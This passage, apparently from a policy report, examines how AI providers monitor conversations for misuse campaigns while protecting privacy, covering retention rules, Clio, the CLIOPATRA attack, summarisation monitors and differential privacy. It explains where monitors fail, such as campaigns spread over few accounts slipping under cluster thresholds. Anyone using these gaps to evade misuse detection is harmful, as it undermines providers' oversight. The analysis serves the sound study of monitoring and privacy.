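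Some business customers have a stricter arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction individually. Like any check of single conversations, these systems can therefore miss harm that is visible only across many interactions.

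Anthropic tried to close this gap in June 2026 by requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic called the policy "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic also predicted that customers would dislike the policy and that the company could lose business if competitors didn't follow.

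OpenAI didn't follow Anthropic in requiring data retention. In August it previewed a way to keep zero retention, and within weeks Anthropic was offering zero retention too. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from businesses. The headline slightly overstates the change, since 30 days is still the default minimum for these models, including Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications while Anthropic introduces a replacement.

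Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them. It can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It may then keep encrypted logs that staff normally can't read or, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, keep flagged content that staff can read.

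Access rules matter as much as retention periods. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that, by default, no employee can read the conversations it keeps from these business customers. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

### Legal limits in the EU and the US

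The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using information about identifiable people, collect only what a stated purpose requires, and delete the information once it is no longer needed for that purpose. A company that searches for misuse would normally cite its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis, and it has to weigh those interests against the intrusion on its users. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, which is one reason to have a person review bans.

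Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) summarises three tests of anonymity from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, the body that coordinates national regulators. Under these tests, nobody should be able to find a combination of attributes unique to one person, match the data to information about the same person elsewhere, or draw a specific conclusion about an individual.

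A count of how often an assistant recommends each heat pump can pass these tests, but a list of linked accounts can't, because its purpose is to connect records about the same person. A provider that looks for campaigns in Europe therefore has to justify using personal data, even if it calls its analysis anonymous.

American law places fewer general limits on what a company may look for in its own records. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. The Stored Communications Act, passed in 1986, limits when a communications service may disclose the content of messages, with exceptions for emergencies. It is debatable how far the act covers conversations with a chatbot. Some states, including California, give consumers rights over their data, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises.

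### How Clio works

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study patterns in millions of conversations without having staff read them. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced it in December 2024, and the company renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. **Extract features.** A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details. Software records simple facts such as the number of turns.
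2. **Cluster.** Clio turns the answers to one question into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. **Drop small clusters.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Summarise.** A model reads a sample of the extracted answers from each remaining cluster and writes a title and short description, again without personal details.
5. **Check.** Another model reads the descriptions and removes clusters that still reveal private information.

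Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to a narrow kind of marketing text. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, to include anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff, so Clio drops small clusters. The same rule would hide a campaign run from three accounts, but the 40,000 housing letters would be easy to see because they came from 4,000 accounts.

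Clio has found real campaigns, including a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Anthropic banned the accounts, which required someone to trace an anonymous cluster back to particular accounts. Clio's privacy layers protect users while analysts browse, but can't protect users the company then decides to investigate.

### How well Clio's accuracy and privacy held up

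To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test contained no campaigns, so it didn't measure how many Clio would find.

Results also depend on the question researchers ask. Anthropic warns outside researchers that if they ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. The descriptions can also make conversations sound worse than they were, partly because Clio's instructions encourage clear accounts of harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) adds that such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The outside researchers first tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked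 there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters. In *CLIOPATRA*, however, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) later ran a local copy of Clio and acted as an outsider who could influence its input. They placed 100 invented medical chats among real ones and tried to discover each patient's illness. With Claude models they succeeded for 39% of the chats, compared with 22% for educated guesses based on the patient's age, sex and one symptom.

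That test used samples of only 1,000 chats and skipped Clio's final check, which the researchers examined separately and found unreliable. When the samples had 100,000 chats and the attacker knew more symptoms, the attack recovered the illness in only 2% of cases. But every illness it extracted was correct, so the few people it exposed would have had no protection.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward, because it draws each study's conversations at random from a very large volume and announces the dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic now lets outside researchers design studies, so a researcher, or someone close to one, could know enough to try. The two sides disagree about how practical the attack is, but neither claims that Clio's design makes it impossible.

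Before publishing the results of those studies, which covered about 750,000 conversations, Anthropic also paid for a test of whether users could be identified from the results. It gave a lab at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try. The lab identified nobody, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. If it did the same in its safety work, it would miss more small campaigns.

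Even a well-chosen minimum can fail when someone combines several published numbers. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. Clio hides the last category because it is too small, but anyone can subtract to find that one conversation showed high frustration.

### Hierarchical summarisation

Clio protects people's privacy by removing details, while a monitor described by Sumers and colleagues keeps the details and restricts who may read them. One model summarizes each exchange, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. Another reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, then describes the overall pattern and rates its possible harm.

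The report cites specific exchanges, so a reviewer can read those and a random sample of others before deciding whether the user did anything wrong. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the original text. That seems right, because a summary of someone's medical questions may be as sensitive as the questions themselves.

Human raters judged 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. The monitor also flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, which weren't specifically mentioned in its instructions. Sumers and colleagues found the reports covering all of a user's exchanges reliable in practice but don't publish their precision or recall. Because the monitor normally groups exchanges by user, it is better suited to detecting a click farm run from one account than a campaign spread across many.

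### Differential privacy and Urania

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a published result. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that are identical except that one contains an extra record. An analysis M, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

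A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, adding one record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. This limit holds no matter what else an attacker knows or how determined they are.

The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise with an average size of about 1/ε. At an ε of 0.1, a published count is typically off by about ten. An error of that size hardly matters if the true count is 40,000, but it makes a count of three useless. The noise also solves the problem of the frustrated user, because subtracting one noisy count from another doesn't reveal whether a particular person was counted.

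Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania* at Google to do much the same job as Clio with a differential privacy guarantee. It groups conversation embeddings with a differentially private algorithm, adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that appear too small. A language model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most common keywords to a model that writes the cluster's description.

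That last model never receives a conversation, so it can't repeat one even if it fails to follow its instructions, but its descriptions are less detailed. If the keyword list, which may have about 200 entries, has no word for a particular housing plan, the description may mention only letters, housing and councils.

The privacy losses from the stages add up. If clustering uses an ε of 0.5, keyword counts 0.3 and cluster sizes 0.2, the whole analysis has an ε of 1. If the provider builds the keyword list from private conversations, it has to protect that step as well.

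Google has since applied Urania to conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana model to make or edit images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that a simple attack on Urania revealed little about which conversations were in the data, and that evaluators preferred some of Urania's descriptions to those of a system without its privacy guarantee. Both results come from Urania's developers. Other researchers now use Urania as a baseline, and *SHIP* (2026) includes it among five methods with strict differential privacy.

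Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so someone with 50 conversations in the data could have a total ε up to 50 times as large. To protect each person, a provider has to treat all of an account's conversations as a single record, which usually means limiting how much one account can contribute or adding more noise.

### Why strong privacy hides small campaigns

Suppose an analysis does protect each account at level ε, with δ equal to 0. A detector sees only the results and either raises an alarm or stays silent. Let Dₖ be traffic that includes a campaign of k accounts, and D₀ the same traffic without them. Taking the accounts out one at a time, each removal can reduce the chance of an alarm by a factor of at most e^ε. So

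Pr(alarm | Dₖ) ≤ e^ε × Pr(alarm | Dₖ₋₁) ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × Pr(alarm | D₀).

The first probability is the detector's recall and the last is its false-positive rate, which gives

recall ≤ e^(kε) × false-positive rate.

With an ε of 0.1, a campaign of ten accounts and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, recall is at most 2.72 × 0.1%, or 0.27%. Even with a better model, the detector would miss at least 997 of every 1,000 such campaigns.

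| Accounts in the campaign | e^(kε) when ε = 0.1 | Highest possible recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 30 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 148 | 15% |
| 70 | 1,097 | No useful limit |

The top row shows why a provider can't make fair decisions about single accounts under this guarantee. The guarantee requires that any rule for banning an account be almost as likely to flag the account's owner if that person had never used the service.

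Once a campaign uses about 70 accounts, the formula no longer limits recall, although a real detector may still miss the campaign. The housing campaign is far larger than that. If the provider counts at most ten letters from each account, it needs to add noise averaging about 100 to keep ε at 0.1, so 40,000 extra letters would stand out clearly. The count still wouldn't reveal which accounts sent them.

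A provider can detect smaller campaigns by accepting a larger ε. At an ε of 1, the limit no longer applies to campaigns of about seven or more accounts, but one person's data can then make a result 2.7 times as likely. Protecting conversations instead of accounts has a similar effect. Ten accounts with 20 conversations each would count as 200 records, so an ε of 0.1 would no longer hide them, but it would also do little to hide an honest person with 200 conversations.

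Repeated searches make the problem harder because each published result adds to the total privacy loss. To keep the total ε at 0.1 over 30 days, a provider running a new analysis every day could use an ε of only about 0.003 for each one. The noise would then change a simple daily count by about 300 on average.

Population effects are much easier to study. Suppose a provider collects one answer about heat pumps from each of 10,000 users, and the assistant favours one pump by one percentage point. The slant changes the count by about 100. The noise added for differential privacy at an ε of 0.1 has an average size of ten, which is less than the sampling error of about 50. A provider could therefore measure such slants, or how far users converge on one investment fund, without learning what any particular person asked.

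### Whether providers should search for campaigns

The main argument for searching across accounts is that nothing else will work against misuse split into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic needed records from many sessions to work out what the hackers had done in the 2025 espionage campaign. Searching can also protect the customers whose data the provider keeps. Anthropic notes that some misuse involves stolen business credentials, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour.

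One objection is that people may stop asking legitimate questions if they think a company is looking for patterns in what they type. A nurse who suspects fraud at a hospital might ask about billing rules, medical records and whistleblower law in three separate conversations. A cross-account monitor would connect questions like these, and the nurse has good reason to worry about who might see the connection.

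How often this happens is unclear. When users learned in 2025 that OpenAI was preserving their deleted chats, one complaint on X drew more than a million views, as VentureBeat reported. The software engineer Simon Willison predicted that paying customers might switch to other providers. These reactions show that people care about retention, but they don't show how many questions people chose not to ask.

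OpenAI was preserving those chats because a US court had ordered it to in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. OpenAI told users that it normally removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has legal or security reasons to keep them. The order showed how quickly a legal exception can override routine deletion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by calling for an "AI privilege" like the confidentiality between a patient and a doctor.

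If a provider's system groups conversations by subject, a government could demand old chats and also a list of everyone who asked about a protest, with their linked accounts. Deleting the text of the chats doesn't remove this danger if the provider keeps the groups and the links between accounts.

Stored data can also leak, and even condensed notes can reveal a great deal if stolen. Annamalai and colleagues checked the notes that a small Claude model wrote in Clio's first step. The model was instructed to omit identifying details, but its notes included the patient's sex in 53% of the medical chats and the illness in 49%.

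Then there are mistakes, such as false links between strangers and wrongful suspensions like Belo's.

Some of these objections concern keeping data and others concern searching it. Providers already keep ordinary consumer chats until users delete them, because people want to return to old conversations. If a provider stopped searching those chats, the risks of chilled speech and false accusations would fall, but the risks from thieves and courts would remain, and the provider would lose the chance to find campaigns. To search the chats of a bank with zero retention, the provider would have to start storing them, which would create all of these risks. The case for searching is therefore stronger for consumer chats than for zero-retention customers, provided the search is narrow and somebody checks the results.

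### Compromises and what they leave out

One compromise is to leave the data with the customer. Anthropic's new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a business keep its records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Automated monitors analyse a rolling window of that traffic for serious misuse and send any flags to the customer, whose staff can investigate. Anthropic says its own employees don't need to review anything.

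OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also searches for patterns across interactions. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI can act on this information, but its staff can't read the conversations unless the customer shares them. According to Axios, OpenAI designed the system for eligible business and API customers, so it doesn't affect people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

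Both designs should work well when an employee misuses a bank's account or a thief steals its access key, because the bank wants to know. They seem weaker when the customer itself is the problem, since an alert would mainly warn a fraudulent company, although either provider could still suspend its access. It's also unclear how well these systems could detect a campaign split between two customers, because a category and a severity rating give little information for linking the two accounts.

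Appeals become harder too. If OpenAI suspends a customer by mistake, its staff can't check the conversations, so the customer may have to reveal private material to clear its name. *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists appeals, software updates and incident response among the unsolved problems with this approach. Tetali, who wrote it and works on these systems at OpenAI, still prefers technical barriers to promises about staff behaviour. One such barrier is remote attestation, which lets a computer prove to an outsider which software it is running.

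Tiered access can limit how much the provider's own staff see of users' activity. Most analysts need only cluster descriptions, while a smaller team can see which accounts belong to a suspicious cluster. Reviewers would have to record a reason before opening the conversations. Anthropic already does some of this. It gave outside researchers only grouped results, and when those results contain signs of misuse, it passes the grouped data to its safety team.

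Keeping conversations only briefly reduces what a thief or court can obtain, but a patient operator can wait until they are deleted. A provider could delete the text after 30 days and keep a less revealing record for longer, such as Magnet's row of ones and zeros. Reviewers could no longer check old entries against the text, so those entries could justify a closer look at new activity but never a ban by themselves.

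Outside audits could test whether a provider follows its own rules. The Imperial audit was narrower. It tested whether an outsider could identify people from published clusters that Anthropic had already reviewed, and didn't cover Anthropic's internal use of the tool or its general handling of user data. A fuller audit would compare the log of staff access with the reasons reviewers gave. It would also need to check a random sample of the accounts the search had flagged and publish how many belonged to people who had done nothing wrong.
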